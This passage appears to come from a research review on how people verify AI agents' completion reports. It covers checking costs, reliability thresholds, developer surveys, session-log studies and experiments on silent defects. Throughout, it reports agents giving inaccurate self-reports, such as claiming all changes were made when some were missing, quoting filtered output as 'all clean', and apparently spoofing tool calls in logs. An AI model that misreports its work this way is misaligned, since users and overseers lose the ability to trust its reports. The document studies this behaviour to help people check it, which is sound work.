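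A busy user of an agent may stand to lose much more by skipping a check than these participants did. They knew how often a green light was wrong, and they lost four points for each missed fault. If the user stands to lose 240 minutes, the 15-minute comparison is worth making unless her time is almost twice as valuable as usual. If workload reduced her checking as sharply as it reduced theirs, she would skip many checks worth making.

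### Whether 70% reliability is a threshold

Human-factors researchers have also proposed a simpler test, based on a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. Wickens and Dixon estimated that automated aids stop helping people when their reliability falls below about 70%. If that applied to completion reports, a user could ignore reports from any agent below that level and trust the rest.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the figure. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored a comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference, with a few scores of 2 or −2 where a study tested several levels of reliability. The straight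 line they fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, some of them not in the original analysis, and used the size of each effect instead of a score based on statistical significance. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did any harm, and without them there would have been no crossing point to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks.

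Even a precise threshold would be hard to apply to agents, because these studies define reliability as the share of all the aid's outputs that were correct. The agent in the 100-task example correctly reported 8 failures and 78 successes, so its reliability is 86%. If it had reported success every time, its reliability would still have been 80%, well above the threshold, but the user would have learned nothing from its reports. Rein and colleagues had a similar problem with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Whether it met their threshold depended on how many uneventful pairs of aircraft they counted as cases where it was right not to give an alert. They also found no reliable link between PPV and how much an aid helped, and they did not examine NPV, the value that matters to someone reading a success report.

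The studies also don't show when a user can safely skip checking, because they compared how well participants did with and without the aid when all of them could see the raw data in full. The equivalent for agents would be to have people inspect every folder, some after reading the report and some without it. That might show whether reports distract people who are going to look anyway.

A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how much time a mistake would waste. If 5% of success reports are false and a mistake would waste a 40-hour week, the 15-minute check saves 108 minutes on average. If 40% are false but a mistake would waste only half an hour, the check saves 10.8 minutes on average, which is less than it takes, so it isn't worth making.

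Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even if they would do better to ignore it. A user who has found many false reports from an agent on one kind of job may do best to skip the report and check the folder directly.

### Checking before the agent finishes

If an agent makes a mistake early in a task and builds on it, a user who checks only at the end may need most of the work redone. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for deciding when an agent should pause and ask the user to confirm its progress. The model compares the time spent on confirmations with the time needed to find an error, correct it and redo the steps that followed, then chooses the pauses that should make the whole task fastest.

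In a test of the model, 48 participants supervised agents in three kinds of task and repaired the agents' mistakes. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the model's pauses than with a single confirmation at the end, and 39 participants preferred the pauses. The test did not include a simpler schedule, such as one pause halfway through, which might have worked as well.

The best number of pauses also depends on how often the agent goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite success rates of 30% to 60% on benchmarks such as OSWorld, whereas the agent Kumar and colleagues ran in 2026 solved about 80% of its OSWorld tasks. As errors become rarer, each pause catches fewer of them but takes the user just as long. A pause before an irreversible step can still be worthwhile, because *L* may be very large there even if *q* is small.

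### What a passed check proves

A check can pass when the work is faulty. How much a pass should reassure the user depends on how many faulty results would also have passed. If correct work always passes, the chance that a report is still false after a passed check is

*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*)

Of the 90 success reports in the 100-task example, 78 were true and 12 were false. Suppose the user runs a generic test, such as checking that the files open without an error message, and 80% of faulty results pass it. She then accepts 9.6 false reports along with the 78 true ones, so 11% of the reports she accepts are false, barely better than the 13.3% she started with. If she instead uses a targeted check that only 10% of faulty results pass, she accepts 1.2 false reports, and the share drops to 1.5%.

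Repeating a weak test doesn't make it stronger. If she opens the files a second time, the same faulty results will pass again. Likewise, the 225 tests that passed before an agent pushed its changes to the wrong copy of a project could not have revealed the mistake, because none checked where the changes went. For that fault *d* was zero, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would not have raised it.

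A check may also reject correct work. If the targeted check wrongly rejects 5% of good results, she will investigate about four of the 78 completed tasks unnecessarily, and roughly a quarter of the failures it reports will be false alarms. The time she loses on them belongs in *C*. A passed check remains almost as reliable as before, since 1.6% of accepted reports would be false instead of 1.5%.

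These percentages depend on how many faulty results a check would miss, which she usually has to guess. She can improve the guess by trying the check on work she knows to be faulty. For example, she could remove one invoice from a copy of the folder, replace another with a duplicate, and see whether her comparison reveals both changes.

### Finding a check that would reveal the fault

To find a targeted check, the user can go through five steps.

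1. Restate the required outcome. She should work from her original request, because the report may describe a slightly different task that the agent did complete.
2. Find the claim that her next decision depends on. If she is about to tell her accountant that the invoices are ready, it matters that they are all there and that he can open them. How the agent sorted them may not matter.
3. Name something she would see if that claim were false and wouldn't see if it were true. If she can't think of anything, the check she has in mind probably won't help.
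4. Look at the delivered thing itself, and make sure that it is the right file, in the right version, in the right account, and that it went to the right recipient.
5. Write down what she didn't check, so that neither she nor anyone who takes over the work later assumes that she did.

The third step rules out many checks that seem reasonable. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added commands to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. Reading the new code would have confirmed that the commands were there. But when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared, because the agent's routine discarded every command since each one began with a comment. Restarting the server was the better check because its result depended on whether the tables existed.

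The fourth step matters because there may be several copies of the work. In another of their cases, an agent wrote a fix and reported that it was "already on that PR". But the pull request had been merged into the main project over an hour before the agent created the fix, so the fix was on the agent's branch but not in the merged code. A user who checked only the branch would have found the fix and accepted the report.

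For the second and third steps, Yang and colleagues suggest a question for each of their four categories of unfaithful claim. The table applies their questions to the invoice task.

| Kind of claim | Question to ask | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| The task succeeded | Which required outcome has the agent established, and under what conditions? | Are all 212 invoices there, and can the accountant open them from his own account? |
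| The agent observed something | What action, number or result does the record show? | Does the full output of the copying commands contain any errors? |
| The evidence concerns a particular item | Does it belong to the source, item and version that the report names? | Did the agent count the files in the shared folder or in the original one? |
| Something has a particular cause | What supports this explanation over others? | If the agent blames permissions for missing files, do those files have different permissions from the rest? |

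The questions follow from the errors that Yang and colleagues found, but they haven't tested whether people who ask them make better decisions.

#### A coding task

A task from the same collection shows how the steps work together. An agent had to add a dropdown for choosing a domain on a web page. It changed one form and the server code, and the program built successfully. It then reported, "All changes are in place." But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes.

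Anyone choosing a domain on the page was supposed to get a list. The user's decision to accept the work depended on the word "all". If the claim was false, at least one control would still let her type a domain freely. The successful build couldn't reveal this because a program with text boxes would also build. She could check by opening the page, adding one entry and editing another, which would probably take a minute or two.

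She would need to make sure the page was running the new code, or she might reject a good change because she was looking at the old version. If both controls showed a list, she could accept the claim about the page and note that she hadn't tested whether the program saved the chosen domain correctly.

#### An office task

One task Zhou and colleagues gave agents was to enter scanned invoices in a spreadsheet and email it to a reimbursement office. Suppose an agent does this with 40 invoices and reports, "I entered all 40 invoices and emailed the spreadsheet to the reimbursement office." The user paid all the invoices with one company card and plans to throw away the paper copies.

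She needs the office to have a spreadsheet that lists every invoice once, with the right amount. Counting the rows would take seconds but wouldn't reveal a misread amount, or a duplicate in place of a missing invoice. She can learn more by comparing the total with the card statement, since either error would normally make the two differ. Two errors could cancel out, so if the total is large she might also compare the individual amounts.

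She should open the attachment in the sent message, since the agent may have corrected the copy on her computer after sending the email. She should also compare the recipient's address with the one on the office's website. Even then, the message in her sent folder doesn't prove that the office received it, and the matching total doesn't show that the dates are right. She could keep the paper copies until the office confirms the claim, which takes almost no effort and makes *L* much smaller.

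Asking the agent to prepare the email without sending it would have been even better. She would have done the same comparison, but if the total had been wrong, she could have corrected the spreadsheet before anyone at the office saw it.

### Evidence the agent doesn't control

Two checks that take the same time can differ in how much they depend on the agent. If the agent misunderstood the task, its report, the evidence it chose and the tests it designed may all reflect the same misunderstanding. The table lists kinds of evidence from least to most independent, based on who controls each one rather than on measured results.

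| Evidence | Why it could still mislead the user |
|---|---|
| The agent's answer when she asks again | It may misread the same output in the same way |
| Output that the agent quotes in its report | The agent chose which lines to show |
| Tests that the agent wrote | They may test its own idea of the task |
| A review by a second AI model | The reviewer may rely on the same files and make similar mistakes |
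| The execution log | It records what the agent did, which may not show whether the outcome is right |
| The delivered work, which she opens herself | She may see something different from what the recipient sees |
| A record that the agent can't write to | It may not cover the point in question |

Asking the agent again is worthwhile because it takes seconds and the agent may admit that something is unfinished. If it repeats that everything is finished, *q* hardly changes.

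Quoted output can be genuine and still leave out the line that matters, as the filtered output behind the "all clean" report did. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents show the evidence next to each claim and state what they haven't checked. For the plugin that started in a test and then hung, they propose a report saying that it had started with a stand-in for the real program, but that starting it in the real one hadn't been checked. A user who read that would know what to try next, although the agent would still decide what to include.

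The execution log is a better source than the agent's quotes from it, but the agent can sometimes affect what the log contains. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found spoofed tool calls in some of the agent transcripts they examined (METR, 2026).

When the user opens the delivered work, she no longer depends on the agent's description of it. But she owns the shared folder, so she can open the invoices even if her accountant can't. To find out whether he can, she has to sign in with an account with only his permissions or ask him to try.

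The hardest records for an agent to affect are those that other people or companies keep, such as a bank statement, a courier's delivery record or a reply from the accountant. An agent that can use her email or bank account may still prompt such a record, for instance by making a payment, but it can't edit the bank's copy afterwards.

Independent evidence is useful only if it would differ when the claim is false. For example, an agent might report that it put a supplier's invoice in a shared folder. The agent can't control a bank statement showing that the user paid the supplier, but the statement would look the same if the agent had put the wrong supplier's invoice in the folder. The user would learn more by opening the file, even though the agent put it there.

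## What users do to confirm an outcome

Most of the evidence on how people treat completion reports in daily work comes from software developers. Researchers asked them directly in two studies. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026.

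Developers confirm an agent's work in roughly five ways. Only some are independent checks, which give evidence about the outcome that doesn't come from the agent's account.

| What the user does | Independent check? |
|---|---|
| Reads the report and nothing else | No |
| Glances at the changes | Yes, if she looks at the changed files and not at the agent's summary of them, but a glance seldom shows whether the result works |
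| Runs the result | Yes, if she runs it herself, though tests that the agent wrote may share its mistakes |
| Consults a separate source | Yes, if the agent didn't produce the source |
| Asks the agent whether it is sure | No |

### Reading the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a developer who hands over a task, steps away, reads the agent's message on returning, "perhaps glances at a diff, and moves on." (A diff shows which lines changed.) They call this an ordinary way of working, but they didn't measure how common it is. That would be hard to measure from logs, because when a developer accepts a report without checking it, the only sign in the log is her next request.

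The interviews suggest why people might not check beyond an agent's report. Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They did most of their checking afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four rules of thumb that made this checking quicker: a good plan means good work, passing tests mean correct code, a quick look will reveal problems, and it is reasonable to trust the agent in an unfamiliar area.

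The rule about plans is the least direct way to check the outcome. One developer looked at the plan and objected to anything that seemed wrong, but didn't care what the agent did between the plan and the result. Reviewing a plan can prevent misunderstandings, but it can't show that the agent followed the plan, and agents often don't.

### Glancing at the changes

Before sharing new code, one of the interviewed developers looked through its method signatures, the lines that name each piece of a program and list its inputs. If a method seemed out of place, the developer asked the agent whether it was needed. This quick check can reveal an unnecessary method, but it would probably miss a wrong calculation inside a necessary one. The same developer compared the agent's work with its stated reasoning and closing summary, to see that "it did the right thing based on what it said." This comparison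 could expose an inconsistency, but not a misunderstanding of the task.

Another developer read and approved every line of the agent's code, because colleagues would expect an explanation of exactly how it worked. This takes longer than it may seem, because the agent can change other parts of the program while fixing a fault, and developers then feel they have to review everything again.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 52% of developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, and 56% said they inspected diffs. But 69% thought line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. *Hedwig* (2026) includes a smaller survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents,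 whose most common worry was subtle bugs that pass review (13 of 21).

### Running the result

Users can find out immediately that a report is false by trying the result. In the database repair described earlier, the agent's new code looked right, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. Developers often use automated tests instead. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 38% of developers said they relied on such tests when reviewing an agent's code.

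The independence of such tests depends on who writes them, who runs them and who reads the output. One interviewed developer agreed on test cases with the agent, then had the agent run them and show the results, because bad results were easier to spot than bad code. Seeing the test program's own output gives the user some evidence beyond the agent's word, which she doesn't get from a sentence saying that the tests passed.

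Another developer argued that nobody would need to read an agent's code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the designer wanted. That condition is hard to meet, because people would have to work out what could go wrong with the code instead of reading it, and any requirement they didn't think to test would go unchecked.

### Consulting a separate source

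A developer can compare the work with something the agent didn't write. In the survey, 63% said they compared an agent's output with the requirements, the most common review method that Wu and colleagues report. This helps catch an agent that did the wrong task well, if the developer examines the output itself and not the agent's description of it. Fewer said they relied on another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%). Only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so most apparently made little use of a record that could show an agent's report was wrong.

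One interviewed developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. The second agent has the advantage of not having seen the first one's report, but it may still make the same mistakes.

Some developers simply trusted the agent when they couldn't judge the work themselves, which is when they most need outside evidence. One released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit." A reader who doesn't know the language will catch few faults, even by reading every line. Under the earlier rule, *C* was high and *d* was low. Asking a colleague who knew Go, or trying the feature with difficult inputs, might have been a better use of the same time.

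### Asking the agent

Some developers interviewed asked their agents why a plan needed two classes or whether an approach was right. One had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change, to see whether the main parts were connected. The diagram may have made the change easier to understand, but it could repeat the agent's mistakes because the agent drew it.

Neither the interviews nor the survey shows how often users ask "Are you sure?" after an agent reports that a task is done. Chat logs would include the question, so it should be easier to count than most other checks, but the count would not show whether users accepted the answer or then checked the outcome themselves.

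### Whether people check more when more is at stake

The developers in the interviews adjusted their checking to the job, which fits the rule for when a check is worth doing. One let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Another sometimes reviewed an agent's additions to an existing product more strictly than a colleague's.

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about how much freedom they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, from documentation to security. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. For six of seven types of agent action, the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also gave approval without close review more often than other developers did. These questions didn't cover how developers check finished work, and a developer who approves actions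 freely may still inspect the outcome carefully. Still, how closely people supervise an agent may depend more on personal habit than on the stakes.

### What developers say and what logs record

Two large analyses of session logs allow a comparison with the survey. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a collection of sessions, also called SWE-chat, that had grown to almost 18,000 by September 2026. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined an earlier version of that collection with chat histories that developers had saved in public projects, for a total of 20,574 sessions. They used a language model to find episodes of misalignment, which they define as breakdowns that become visible when a developer corrects the agent or objects. A second pass removed candidates that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes.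 Two experts examined 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

| | What developers told Wu and colleagues | What the logs record |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code | 52% carefully review most or all of it | 59.4% of agents' code ends up in saved versions of the project (Baumann and colleagues) |
| Stepping in | 57% watch the agent's output and intervene when needed | Users interrupt 3.5–5.2% of turns and object after about 46% (Baumann and colleagues) |
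| False claims of completion | 41% often see an agent claim completion when parts are missing or broken | 22.58% of misalignment episodes involve an inaccurate self-report (Tang and colleagues) |

The columns cover different people and count different things, so the difference between two numbers in the same row doesn't measure how much developers exaggerate. But the logs show that many developers respond actively to agents' messages.

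Developers threw away about 30% of the code that agents wrote, and agents themselves replaced most of the other code that wasn't kept. Developers may discard code because a check revealed a fault, but also because it was a temporary script or they changed their minds. Keeping code doesn't prove that they checked it. In vibe coding sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the saved code, developers kept 65.0% of the agent's output, compared with 55.9% when they wrote some of the code themselves.

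Baumann and colleagues point out that vibe coders might keep more of the agent's code because it was closer to what they wanted, or because they examined it less. The results of a security scan fit the second explanation better. Vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 suspected vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for jointly written changes. This is only suggestive, since the two groups may have been building different kinds of software. The paper's figure for the overall share of code that survives has also changed between versions. Tang and colleagues quote 44% from an earlier one.

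Users objected after 46% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something failed. A user who writes that a page is still broken has probably opened the page, but one who asks for a different design may not have checked anything. These figures come from Claude Code, where the median turn lasted about 20 seconds. A developer can see most of what the agent does in exchanges this quick, but she is less able to judge a report on hours of unattended work.

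#### Corrections of false reports

The 22.58% comes to about 3,640 episodes. In some, the agent said a user interface feature worked, and the developer immediately replied that it still failed. In others, the agent said an upload, test or deployment had succeeded, and the next turn showed that it had not. In both cases, running or opening the result was enough to show that the report was wrong.

Only 1,504 of the episodes (9.33%) had a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. An episode counts only if a developer objected or corrected the agent, so the data normally omit errors that an agent finds and repairs before anyone complains. The data therefore can't show whether agents rarely catch their own mistakes. Problems without a visible resolution may also have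 been fixed, because people often report a failure and then move on once it is fixed without saying so.

Inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of misalignment episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of misalignment per user message fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. Part of the increase in share may come from a shift toward command-line agents, whose episodes more often involve inaccurate self-reports (26.66%) than those of agents built into code editors (20.36%). Within each group, the increase was not statistically significant.

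#### Approvals and interruptions

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. In the survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. How carefully developers review an agent's code is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they read its requests.

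In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code. dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users more often let the agent work without approving each step, but interrupted it more often. jc-aiwiki's summary of the study puts automatic approval at 20% among new users and over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approved 93% of the agent's requests. These figures are second-hand, and the last needs particular caution.

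Even if the 93% figure is right, it doesn't show that users approve requests without reading them, since a perfectly attentive user would approve 93 of every 100 requests if 93 were harmless. The interruptions suggest that some experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead watch for trouble. Neither approving nor interrupting an action confirms its outcome, because both happen before the user can see the final result. A user who allows the command that copies her invoices still has to check whether it copied all 212.

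### People who are not programmers

The nearest evidence on other occupations also comes from a coding agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. A language model inferred each user's occupation and judged whether each session had succeeded. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the transcript also contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, a saved change that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. Among sessions that changed code, 34% of those by people in software occupations were verified successes, compared with 29% of those by everyone else.

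The small gap doesn't show that the two groups check their agents' work about equally. A session could count as verified because the agent ran tests that passed, even if the user never looked at the results. A user who opened the finished product, found that it worked and closed the chat may have left no evidence of checking.

Knowing the subject seemed to matter more than being a programmer. Sessions in which the user appeared to be a novice at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. But the model's expertise ratings depended partly on what users asked the agent to verify. A user who asks for a test is more likely both to receive a high rating and to have a passing test in the transcript, so the method may account for some of the relationship.

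By April 2026, writing and data analysis made up about 20% of the sessions, double their share six months earlier. A presentation has no test suite, so the user's confirmation will often be the only firm evidence in the log that it was right.

None of these studies observed people using browser, shopping or office agents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered two collections of records from agents that operate phone or computer interfaces, but one contained no agent-written text, and they did not process the other in time. Applying the developers' figures to the user with the invoices would be a guess. She might find checking easier, because she can count files without special training. But developers usually have a diff that shows exactly what changed, and she may have nothing similar for a shared folder.

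### What chat logs miss

A conversation log records what the user typed to the agent. A user who counts the files in the folder may type nothing, whether she finds all 212 or finds 14 missing and copies them herself. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out such silent repairs, and that small coding errors are more likely to go unrecorded than failures to follow instructions, which users tend to complain about. From the log alone, a user who checks everything and finds no faults looks the same as one who never checks.

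This makes the number of complaints a poor measure of either false reports or checking. Suppose an agent sends 100 success reports, of which 20 are false. Users check half of the reports, catch 80% of the false ones they check, and complain in the chat about three quarters of those they catch. The chat log then contains 20 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 6 complaints. If a better agent sends only 10 false reports but users check every report, the log again contains 10 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 6 complaints, even though the number of false reports has halved and the rate of checking has doubled.

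Yang and colleagues began with 1,221 records that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reports. After they required a matching transcript, a challenge from the user, and an admission or correction from the agent, 297 cases remained.

The random sample avoids this problem because it didn't depend on complaints, and 37.24% of its reports contained an unfaithful claim. Users probably let many such claims pass. They may have missed the claims, or noticed them and not cared.

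The measured error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Baumann and colleagues mention that Transluce analyzed SWE-chat and found agents overselling their success in only 1.8% of sessions. Users' vigilance can't explain the gap between that figure and 37.24%, since neither depends on a user complaining. The gap probably reflects how serious a misstatement had to be for the researchers to count it.

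The people in these collections may also be unusual, since they chose to record and publish their sessions. Surveys can reach other people and ask about checks made outside the chat, but they depend on memory and honesty, and respondents may want to appear careful. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most because people had finished too quickly. One rejected response included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that a chatbot wrote it.

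To learn how often people confirm an outcome, researchers would need to record, with permission, what users open and run after reading a report. They would also need to establish separately whether the report was true. The logs of saved code provide a little of this evidence by showing what developers kept, but they don't show whether anyone looked at the code first.

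## How well users' checks catch hidden failures

In the main laboratory experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues recorded what people did after a coding agent finished and checked whether the work was correct. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each did six short programming tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed a set of supplied tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, a fault that broke one of the task's requirements but that the supplied tests didn't reveal.

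Participants couldn't submit their work until the supplied tests passed. The researchers told them beforehand that these tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, reread the task description and question the agent.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), not counting one task that produced no usable result. The six self-described beginners fixed 17% of the defects in their tasks, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did.

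### Where the checks broke down

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the passing tests. Dissanayake and colleagues used the participants' messages, test runs and edits to trace how far each attempt got.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied tests | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given | 23 |
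| Tested a plausible risk that wasn't the problem | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Recognised and fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect without a targeted check | 2 |

Participants' main difficulty was thinking of the right check. In 34 of the 43 failures (the first five rows), the participant never produced a result that could have exposed the defect. When participants did produce such a result, they understood it in 30 of 35 cases.

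One of the tasks, on billing, shows why. The agent had to write a function that calculates each member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. Refunds should reduce the total and cancelled charges should have no effect. The agent's code treated refunds like cancelled charges and ignored them. Suppose a participant tries three inputs of her own:

| Input for one member | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
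|---|---|---|
| $60 approved | $60 | $60 |
| $60 approved, another $20 cancelled | $60 | $60 |
| $60 approved, $60 refunded | $0 | $60 |

The faulty code passes the second test, just as correct code would. She might still reasonably feel that she had been careful, since she had picked a requirement from the description and made up an input for it. Only the third test exposes the defect. A smaller refund would also have exposed it, but with an equal refund the total should be zero, so the result is easy to read.

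Participants caught this defect more often than any other. The six tasks varied enormously:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not the latest one | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
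| Attendance | Drops members from their other classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as though they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

In the conflicts task, the code correctly handled classes that overlapped and classes with a gap between them. It failed only when one class ended at the exact minute the next began. To catch the defect, a participant had to think of that case or notice that a "less than or equal to" in the code should have been "less than". The overall figure of 39% is an average over six particular defects, so six others could have given a very different figure.

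One participant who caught the defect in the tags task said the supplied example didn't mix capital and small letters, although the description said that capitals shouldn't matter, so they tried a mixed-case input and it failed. Others left the choice of check to the agent. One pasted in the instructions and asked the agent to handle edge cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them.

Outside programming, people can also check a lot without learning much. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with chatbots, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool. Some of those who trusted chatbots most checked the information with the same chatbot that had given it to them.

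If the user with the invoices caught only 39% of false reports, her 15-minute comparison would save 12 minutes on average instead of 29, so it would no longer be worth making.

### Judging the agent's tests

A user who lets the agent write the tests has to judge whether they test the right thing. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to make a similar judgment about assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition doesn't hold. Participants saw a function, a description of what it should do and an AI-written assertion about its result, and judged whether the assertion was correct. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart but missed about half the errors. Their confidence averaged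 about 4 out of 5 for both kinds.

The paper opens with an example assertion whose two flaws are easy to miss. It tests a function that should return true if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold, and false otherwise. When the function returns true, the assertion checks that some pair of numbers is that close, but it considers only pairs with different values. Given the list 3, 3, the function would correctly return true and the assertion would raise an error. The assertion also checks nothing when the function returns false, so a function that always returned false would pass.

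Kaufman and colleagues showed most of the assertions with a comment explaining them in plain English, and the rest without one. The comments didn't improve accuracy overall. Poor comments made people less accurate than good comments did, and more confident than they were with no comment (4.25 against 3.99). The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models probably write fewer wrong ones, which would help users but wouldn't make them better at spotting the wrong ones that remain.

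### Confidence, time and thoroughness

Participants in the silent-defect experiment were usually sure of their work when it was wrong. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost no help in telling whether they had fixed the defect. In the first round of three tasks, it averaged 4.30 when they had fixed it and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

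Time separated the two groups better. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. But the 10.8 minutes include time spent repairing the code, so part of the difference is a result of finding the defect, not a cause. The tasks that took longest also didn't have the best results. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the conflicts task and caught one of 12 defects, but they spent 6.1 minutes on the billing task and caught nine.

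Participants who fixed a defect went without typing for 62% of the task, compared with 43% for the other participants. They may have been reading or thinking, though a keyboard log can't show this. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish the two groups.

Asking users whether they checked a task more thoroughly than usual may be more useful than asking whether they are confident. Participants rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen participants caught one of their two silent defects and missed the other, and they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on average for the one they caught. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's usual ratings. People who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't spend more time on their tasks or run the code more often than people who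 gave themselves low ratings.

### What the alarm model predicts

The supplied tests worked much like an alarm that sounds only when the code fails. By design, half of the agent's passing code had a silent defect, so the NPV was 50%. Participants weren't told this, but after the first round they saw how their three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% (10 of 36) to 51% (18 of 35). This fits Schuler's finding that people adapt to the NPV, at least when they get feedback.

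Participants went beyond the supplied tests in 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second. The share who produced evidence revealing the defect rose from 42% to 57%, and the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%, though only the second increase was statistically significant. The usual way to measure reliance, by how often people check, would have missed this change. In most alarm experiments, a person who looks at the gauge learns whether there is a fault, but participants here could check and learn nothing. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of the improvement. One participant, surprised to have failed a first-round task, concluded that there might be a trap in the questions and checked harder afterwards.

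Dissanayake and colleagues also asked whether people check more carefully after a visible failure. When the silent defect came in the task right after the visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The researchers suggest that a visible failure may briefly renew people's scrutiny and that one success may be enough to end it.

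An ideal user in Meyer's sense would react more mildly. A true alarm is evidence that the agent makes mistakes, which is some reason to check its next piece of work more closely. One success should weaken that reason only a little. If alertness had simply worn off, participants would have gone back to fixing about 39% of silent defects, as they did before the visible failure in a round. They fixed only 1 in 11, so fading alertness can't be the whole explanation. The correct task may have made people complacent, or the result may reflect who happened to be in the group, because only six people contributed those 11 cases.

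The six tasks also differed in difficulty and weren't spread evenly over the sequences. The difference in fix rates remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's average, but they still call it suggestive. The baseline is imperfect because everyone had already encountered a visible failure by the start of the second round. The counts are also slightly uncertain. The researchers report an overall rate of 40% after a visible failure, or 14 of 35, but the separate counts of 12 and 1 add up to only 13. One of the published significance results can be reproduced only if the first group fixed 13 of 24, so the missing case probably belongs there.

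### Reading a record of the agent's steps

Many agents show users a trace, a running list of their actions with explanations and often screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people use a trace to find errors. They used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

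In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs and could step in at any time. Even so, the person and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 recipe lists, and 10 of 12 calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the wrong pizza order, the participant read in the trace that the cart contained three items and believed it, but the cart contained two. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

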